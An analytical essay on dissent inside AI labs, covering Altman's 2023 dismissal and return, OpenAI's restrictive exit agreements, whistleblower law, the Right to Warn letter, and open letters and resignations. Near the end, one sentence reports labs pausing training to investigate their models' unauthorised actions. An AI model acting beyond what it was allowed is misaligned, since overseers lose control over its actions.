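The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, on his way to a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

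The board made its public announcement within minutes. It said it no longer had confidence in Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. By the evening there were reports that three senior researchers were leaving too, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

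On Saturday, Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. He had ruled out the reasons most people would have accepted for such a sudden dismissal.

The executives met the directors and warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, since a charity devoted to safe AI might one day have to shut down a dangerous business. But the executives wanted to know why this was such a case, and Sutskever thought it was not.

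That weekend, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, and his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day, according to the New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. On one call, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call say he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it.

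By Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday, employees sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone. They also complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback compares to return of Jobs, Altman* (Constantz) reports that more than 700 people threatened to leave. OpenAI then had about 770 employees, so more than nine in ten signed. According to Hao, Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly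 that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

Toner later told the *Wall Street Journal* that a lawyer had claimed the directors would breach their legal duties if they stayed on and the company fell apart. She called this an "intimidation tactic", according to Fortune (2023), and argued that OpenAI's mission came first.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an investigation. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

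### Why the removal failed

The directors gave staff no reason that anyone could check. Before the vote, they had good grounds for secrecy. Toner has said that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known, and Sutskever feared the same. They still published nothing from the memo after the vote, when Altman knew. One likely reason is that publishing it would have exposed Murati, whose screenshots filled it and whom they had just put in charge. The memo might not have persuaded many people anyway, since so much of it was second-hand. Still, one well-documented example, such as the difference between one approval and three, would have given employees something to weigh against the fear of losing their company.

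That fear was partly about money. OpenAI was preparing a sale in which employees could sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. For some employees it would have been the first chance to turn years of equity into cash, so it's hard to believe that money had no effect on who signed the letter. But the letter can't show how large the effect was, because an employee who wanted the money and one who admired Altman would have signed the same page. Sutskever, who was hardly a typical employee, held equity and testified that he was not worried about losing it.

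Microsoft's offer strengthened a revolt that had already begun, since Brockman had resigned and the executives had started pressing the board before it came. Instead of having to find new jobs separately, 700 people could now threaten to move together to a company that already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. This fits very well with Hirschman's point that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave.

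The offer also undermined the directors' best argument for holding out. They might have accepted OpenAI's collapse if it would have slowed dangerous work or kept that work out of untrustworthy hands. But staff who moved to Microsoft would probably continue the same work under Altman, outside the nonprofit's control.

Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Altman in November 2026 what he had done right, he said the support was not about him in particular and credited the company's success in gathering people motivated by the same mission. This is plausible for many employees, but signing did not necessarily mean having confidence in him. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Weeks earlier he had written to the board that Altman lied, as he confirmed under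 oath in 2026.

Sutskever and Murati's change of sides probably did the most damage. An employee who knew nothing of the memo could see on Monday that the chief scientist and the chief technology officer, who had worked closely with Altman, both wanted him back. That employee would naturally conclude that the allegations were weak, though neither Sutskever nor Murati had said so. Murati's position had also never been quite what the directors seem to have assumed. She said in March 2024 that she had answered directors' questions about Altman with criticism he had already heard from her, and that this did not mean she supported their decision. It was reasonable for the directors to ask her for evidence, but before they voted they also needed to know whether she would defend the dismissal to the staff.

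Even without Sutskever, the three independent directors were a majority of the four who remained, and nobody could legally force them out. They lost because almost nobody was willing to run the company for them. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

### The WilmerHale review

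On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. It looked at the events of 17 November, management problems that people had brought to the old board, and other issues the firm identified. OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024.

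WilmerHale found that the directors had removed Altman because trust had broken down, and that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

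This last conclusion means that the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but not obliged to, as with most chief executives whom boards dismiss. It doesn't settle whether he misled them. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in him and reappointed him as a director. Taylor and Summers later wrote in *The Economist* that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, and that Altman had been highly forthcoming in their own dealings with him.

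WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. This is consistent with Murati's testimony about the safety review, because the directors could distrust what Altman said about safety procedures without thinking any particular product was dangerous. But a reader of OpenAI's summary would not guess that the old board's evidence included an alleged lie about skipping a safety check.

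The public cannot judge how the firm dealt with that allegation, because OpenAI released only a summary. The most useful addition would be a list of the alleged misstatements with a finding on each, which OpenAI could have published without naming witnesses or revealing technical secrets.

Some employees may also not have felt able to speak freely. OpenAI said many employees cooperated, but its summary mentions no confidential way for them to do so. Anyone who agreed with the old directors would have been giving evidence about a chief executive who was already back in charge, and most of their colleagues had just signed a letter demanding his return. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline on the same day as the findings, too late for anyone to use it in the review.

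### Removals at companies with shareholders

An ordinary board reversed itself in much the same way in November 2026, so OpenAI's odd structure may not explain the failure. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as its chief executive after disclosing personal behaviour that its chairman called inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. On 17 November the chairman told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him, but five days later the directors voted unanimously to do so. According to Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026), they said they were satisfied with his candour and that government officials had convinced them his return posed no risk to national security.

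Less of the pressure at Nvidia came from the workforce than at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *'A handshake with Jensen'* (2026) reported that two fund managers whose firms held billions of dollars of Nvidia stock urged the board to keep Huang's return possible, and that an open letter drew more than 200,000 names. The organisers identified about 10,000 of those people as Nvidia employees. President Trump also intervened and claimed some of the credit. The case also differs from OpenAI's because Huang had resigned over personal conduct and his senior executives had not accused him of deceiving the board. Nvidia's shareholders could vote its directors out, which seems to have made the board less willing to resist a popular founder.

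At Uber, the ride-hailing company, investors wanted the founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, removed. In February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment there and of how the company had dismissed her complaints. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to examine its culture, and in June the board adopted his recommendations and made them public. On 20 June, five large investors with about 40% of the votes sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign. He resigned that day, after hours of discussion, but kept his seat on the board.

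Some Uber employees objected, much as OpenAI's did later. More than 1,000 of Uber's over 12,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but the board did not bring him back. The investors had several advantages over OpenAI's directors. They owned a large part of the company and could affect its ability to raise money. Staff had also been reading about the problems for four months, and no competitor had offered to hire everyone who wanted to leave with Kalanick.

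Uber's investors also believed that removing Travis Kalanick would protect the value of their shares. An AI lab's investors would have the same reason to act if a scandal were driving away customers. They would have much less reason if the chief executive were skipping safety tests to release a profitable model sooner. The directors would then have to act against the investors' wishes, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They would also need executives who were willing to repeat their evidence in front of the staff.

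## Contracts that restrict what employees may say

People who leave an AI lab may have signed contracts that limit what they can say about why they left. They accept some restrictions when they join and others when they leave. Journalists often call all of these contracts non-disclosure agreements, or NDAs, although they cover quite different things.

A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it relies only on public facts. An assignment clause gives the company ownership of what employees create in their work, such as code and inventions. A severance agreement sets the terms of an employee's departure. Typically, the company offers money in exchange for the employee's promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. Severance agreements often contain confidentiality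 and non-disparagement clauses too.

Suppose the engineer who found the empty results folder has now left the lab. Each term would affect a different sentence.

| What she might say | Term that could stop her | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The results folder was empty." | Confidentiality | The fact is not public, even if no competitor could use it |
| "I don't trust this company to test its models." | Non-disparagement | It is criticism, though it reveals nothing confidential |
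| "Here is the test I wrote, so you can run it yourselves." | Assignment | The company owns the test |
| "They dismissed me for complaining, and I'm suing." | Release in a severance agreement | She gave up the claim in return for payment |

Non-disparagement clauses are the hardest of these restrictions to defend, because they protect only the company's reputation. They make the most sense at the end of a dispute, when both sides promise to stop criticising each other and the employee gets something extra in return.

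### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement, which she had seen, that barred them from criticising the company for life. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report that they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Futurism quotes her as saying that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

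OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. To keep their units, departing employees had to sign a "general release" within sixty days. The document they received was a long contract with non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, though an employee who read the terms closely on joining might have expected only an ordinary promise not to sue. The confidentiality clause covered the contract itself. A redacted copy of the agreement makes keeping any equity "subject to the effectiveness and non-revocation of this Agreement". OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the periodic sales that were their only way to turn units into cash, so even those who had signed had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

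A typical severance agreement offers something new, such as several months' pay, in return for silence. OpenAI instead put at risk what the employee had already earned. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called this "egregious and unusual". The secrecy clause made the threat more effective because former employees couldn't warn applicants about the agreement, and outsiders couldn't tell whether someone who said nothing was content or afraid.

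Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He wrote that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million. In June he told the Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing confidential documents or decisions that might have supported this claim, so readers couldn't tell whether he had strong evidence.

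The day after Piper's report, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. He apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Even though OpenAI never cancelled any units, the threat could still keep former employees silent if they believed it.

On 22 May, Vox published documents that made Altman's professed ignorance harder to believe. He had signed incorporation papers on 10 April 2023 that, according to Vox, gave the company broad power to take back equity. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Vox found that OpenAI had given two departing employees only seven days to sign. When one asked for more time, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity.

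Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, but he may not have read it, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge".

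On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. This promise covered Kokotajlo too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. However, Press Herald (2024) reported that in August OpenAI's spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company had voided the clauses in May "for all current and former employees". Anyone still bound by an agreement they could not mention would have found it hard to dispute her statement publicly.

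The promise about vested units also left open whether OpenAI could stop its critics from selling them. CNBC reported in June that the company would let current and former employees sell on the same terms.

### What a contract cannot forbid

Even someone who had signed OpenAI's agreement could lawfully have taken some complaints to the government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws that protect investors, and its Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating with its staff about a possible violation of those laws. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, most confidentiality agreements, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. SEC staff also don't need the consent of the company's lawyers to talk to an employee who approaches them.

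The SEC applies the rule to private companies as well as listed ones, and it doesn't have to show that a contract silenced anyone. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000, or $1,000 for each of the 148 former employees who had allegedly signed the agreements at issue. The agreements let them take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award. Foot Locker did not admit the findings. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that many earlier penalties for similar violations were much larger.

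In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop calls the rule "outrageously broad" because it applies to anyone who takes any action to impede a whistleblower. But it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. Our engineer could use it if the lab had told investors that it tests every model, since that statement might have misled them. It would not protect her if she spoke to a reporter or to METR.

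Employees who disclose company documents may face a trade-secret suit as well as a claim for breach of contract. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives immunity from trade-secret claims to a person who discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal, which the public can't read. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer there to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a later trade-secret suit.

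The engineer could therefore give her own lawyer the full evaluation plan, including technical details, while preparing a report that the lab had broken the law. But the immunity requires a suspected violation, so it helps much less if the lab had only voluntarily promised to run the test. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open, and the section does not mention claims for breach of contract.

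California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, sets further limits. Since 2022, an employer there generally can't use a non-disparagement or separation agreement to stop someone disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the person has reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell a departing employee that they may consult a lawyer, and allow at least five business days to consider the agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was about as short as the law allowed, because seven days normally contain five business days. If someone has already filed a claim of workplace harassment or discrimination, a settlement can keep the payment secret but generally not the facts behind the claim.

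These rules don't cover dangers that are legal, so the engineer's contract could still stop her from telling the public about a test that the lab had only promised to run. California also limits assignment clauses by letting employees keep inventions they make in their own time with their own equipment, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business, as a test for AI models would.

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements with employees. A letter on their behalf, dated 1 July 2024, asked the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce its rules swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post, which first reported the letter, said the letter accused OpenAI of requiring staff to get the company's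 consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The letter also alleged that staff had to give up their rights to whistleblower awards, as Foot Locker's former staff did.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This only partly answers the complaint, because an employee who has read the contract but not the policy may still believe they are forbidden to talk to the SEC.

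On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would help show whether the alleged consent requirement had affected anyone.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It may still have found something wrong, since it usually keeps investigations confidential and can close them without comment. The publicity probably achieved more than a fine would have. OpenAI started releasing former staff from the restrictions within a week of Piper's first report. A fine at Foot Locker's rate would be $1 million for a thousand contracts, which is very little for OpenAI.

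### Jeffrey Wigand and CBS

An earlier dispute shows how broad a confidentiality agreement can be. Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson until it dismissed him in March 1993. His severance agreement included a confidentiality clause. Later that year the company sued him, claiming he had broken the agreement by discussing his severance terms. It also suspended benefits that included health insurance for his seriously ill daughter. To get them back, he signed a lifelong agreement so broad that almost any remark about the company could have broken it.

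In August 1995 Jeffrey Wigand gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS had not signed his confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson, but its lawyers worried that the company might sue CBS for billions of dollars for tortious interference, the legal wrong of inducing someone to break a contract. On 12 November CBS broadcast a version of the story without the interview. Critics pointed out that Westinghouse was about to buy CBS and that a huge lawsuit could have upset the sale.

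On 29 November, with a Mississippi court's permission, Wigand then gave a deposition in the state's lawsuit against the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. He risked jail when he returned home to Kentucky, because Brown & Williamson had obtained an order from a court there forbidding him to disclose its secrets. He testified that the company's former chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress about whether nicotine was addictive, which Sandefur denied.

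The Wall Street Journal published parts of Jeffrey Wigand's sealed deposition in January 1996, and CBS broadcast its interview with him on 4 February. Most of what he said was already public by then, so a claim that CBS had induced him to reveal secrets was much less of a threat. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against him as part of the tobacco industry's 1997 settlement with the states.

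Wigand could testify despite his contract because courts generally won't let a private agreement keep relevant evidence from them. If they did, a company could pay every damaging witness to stay silent. But he also needed a state government willing to bring a lawsuit in which his evidence mattered. An AI researcher worried about a lawful but dangerous practice might wait years for such a lawsuit.

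### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs asked companies to give up some of these restrictions voluntarily. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI employees, and four still worked there. Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Under broad confidentiality agreements, staff could therefore raise those risks only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

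The obvious objection to the letter's four principles is that they would expose trade secrets, but it is much stronger against some principles than others. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter, explains what information each principle covers.

Under the first principle, a company would not prohibit criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with an employee's vested equity. Saunders limits the principle to opinions and public information, so it would not expose secrets.

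The second calls for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. These reports could contain trade secrets, and a company can't easily discipline an anonymous person who misuses the system. Saunders gives the example of an employee submitting technical secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping that someone will leak them. But he wants the independent organisation to have a duty to keep reports confidential, and directors are already entitled to see the company's secrets. Federal law accepts a similar risk by giving immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets to government officials. That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to an independent organisation, so a lab would have to agree in advance who could receive reports and how to protect them.

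The third principle would let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. By trade secrets, Saunders means information about how a system works that could help another organisation replicate it. The legal definition also covers business and financial information, so a company could use that definition to forbid much of what he wants to allow. The engineer could probably mention the empty folder under either definition, since knowing about it would not help a competitor.

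The fourth principle would protect people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. It has no exception for trade secrets, and Saunders says it covers all confidential information related to the concern. The objection is strong here, because an employee might wrongly decide that the process had failed, and nobody can make a published training method secret again. The signatories accept that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. In Saunders's example, the company has 30 days to respond before the employee talks to a reporter. Adding the third's exception for trade secrets would deal with most of the remaining risk, and employees would lose little, since they can usually describe a danger without explaining how to build the system.

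The first principle has had the most success. OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared. In July 2024, Anthropic said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with it was free to say so. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised that such clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed.

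Labs have done less about the other three principles. OpenAI and Anthropic both have anonymous channels, but neither has set up the joint route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation that the letter proposed. Google DeepMind comes closer, because it says staff can report to a board member or an outside party. No frontier developer appears to have adopted the fourth principle.

Constantin reported that the House Democrats also asked Altman, in their October 2026 letter, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wrote after OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. If they are right, they would not have needed the fourth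 principle, because the third already lets employees discuss risks with a suitable independent organisation as long as they protect trade secrets.

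## Open letters and public resignations

Employees who can't disclose a lab's files can still say publicly what they think of the lab. An open letter shows how many insiders share a view. Someone who resigns publicly gives a warning under their own name and usually gives something up to do so, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

### Why the first signatures are the hardest

Suppose our engineer drafts her letter asking every lab to let outsiders confirm that promised tests took place, and a hundred colleagues agree with it. A company would find it much harder to dismiss a hundred critics than one, so each colleague would like to see other names before signing.

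The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning also applies to a letter.

If the hundred colleagues each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 then sees one name and signs, the person with a threshold of 2 sees two names and signs, and so on until all hundred have signed.

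If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two names, so the letter would end with one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

In each round, the number of signers equals the number of people whose thresholds are at or below the previous round's total. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by round t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are at or below x. The process stops where F(r) = r, which is at 100% in the first group and 1% in the second.

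A letter with one signature is therefore weak evidence that the other 99 disagree with it. A group can be keener on average than one that acts and still do nothing, if everybody in it wants somebody else to go first. Real groups are probably less sensitive to small differences than the example, because people don't follow fixed rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity. Our engineer could restart the stalled letter by persuading one friend to sign as a favour, since two names are enough to bring in everybody else.

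A person's threshold for signing, meaning how many others must sign first, depends on what they stand to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. At an AI lab, a researcher on an H-1B visa would probably wait for more names than a well-known scientist with several offers, because the researcher normally has 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job. Signing the near-unanimous letter from OpenAI staff in 2023 was less risky because Microsoft had reportedly promised jobs to everyone.

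Anonymity makes it safer to sign an open letter, but anonymous signatures do less to reassure others who are considering signing, and readers can't check who is behind them. The Hill reported that six of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Conditional signatures solve more of the problem. If the engineer promises to publish only once 50 people have signed, anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can sign immediately, knowing that at least 49 others will appear alongside them. The group that stalled at one signature still contains 50 such people, so the letter would come out with 50 names and the rest would then join as before. But somebody has to keep the list secret until publication, and a leak at 30 names would expose people who had agreed to be named only in a group of at least 50.

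Staff also need to know what their counterparts at other companies will do. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter accusing officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

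### Three letters and their results

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, July 1945 | No atomic bombing of Japan unless the US had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them | 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory | President Truman apparently never saw it |
| Google staff letter on Project Maven, April 2018 | End a Pentagon contract and promise never to build warfare technology | More than 3,100 employees at first, later about 4,000 | Google did not renew the contract and banned AI weapons work until 2025 |
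| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | 1,134 on the first day, over 1,300 within a week | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American atomic bomb programme, drafted a petition on 3 July 1945 asking President Truman to rule out using the bomb in that phase of the war. He then softened it to attract more signatures, and sent the final version through official channels because the work was secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bomb went out. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where other scientists were designing the bomb, discouraged anyone there from circulating the petition. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the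 Army classified it.

Many more scientists may have shared some of his doubts. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, only 15% favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Neither the public nor Congress knew about the petition or the poll, so nobody outside the project could pressure Truman.

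The Google employees had much more leverage. Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google's part of it brought in very little money for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion. The staff wrote to their own chief executive, who could end the work without asking anyone. The *New York Times* published the letter, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned over the project. In June 2018, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Fewer than 5% of employees had signed, so a letter can succeed without majority support if the demand costs little to meet and the company needs the people making it. But the company can withdraw the concession once it sees more value in military work. Google dropped its commitment on weapons in February 2025.

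"Pacing the Frontier" is harder to call dissent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

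An employee who signs alongside the chief executive risks little, at least at that company. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have worried about future employers or unwanted attention rather than retaliation. The programmer Simon Willison noted 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

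*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, had signed by the first evening. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The other 90% of Anthropic staff did not necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may not have heard of it on its first day.

The wording made the letter easier to sign, but it also concealed large differences in what signatories believed. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but wanted a plan in case it was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the drafters of playing down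 the risks. He thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines replacing humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defends it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

Thezvi's defence is persuasive for this demand, because preparing to slow down makes sense under both Gao's view and Ball's. It would be less persuasive for a letter meant to tell the public how dangerous insiders think AI is. The separate comments are more informative about that than the number of signatures.

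The letter's effect on policy is uncertain. The two companies later paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, and *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) links those pauses partly to growing concern among staff. But the unauthorised actions alone would have given both companies a reason to pause, and OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

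### What people said when they left

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By his later account, he asked to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned the effort. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, which he said he showed to be false. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Since almost nobody knew his reason, his departure couldn't slow the work or persuade anybody else to leave. He published a full account in 1985 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons.

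Resignations from AI labs are now often public, but many reveal little. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until 9 February 2026, when he posted a farewell letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving. It was unclear from the letter whether he was describing a decision by Anthropic, pressure on the whole industry or his own life. No change at the company is known to have followed.

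Two days later, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a *New York Times* essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which it had begun testing that week. She argued that people tell the chatbot their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs, and that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to use that information to manipulate them. She proposed alternatives, including independent oversight of how the company uses personal data. Anyone could check that the advertisements existed, but her main claim was a prediction about incentives. OpenAI continued the test.

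On 17 May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team was trying to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and in 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike could therefore point to a possible broken promise without disclosing a confidential figure, and reporters knew what to ask. A few days later, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share.

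OpenAI disbanded the team the same week and moved its members to other groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do. On 28 May, OpenAI announced a new board committee on safety and security, and Leike joined Anthropic. The committee's creation suggests that the criticism had some effect, but it's impossible to say how much, because Ilya Sutskever's departure and the scandal over exit agreements came in the same week as Leike's complaint.

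Jacob Coxon's resignation reached by far the largest audience, though it contained almost no new facts. He had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be responsible. According to the translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he also claimed that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press.

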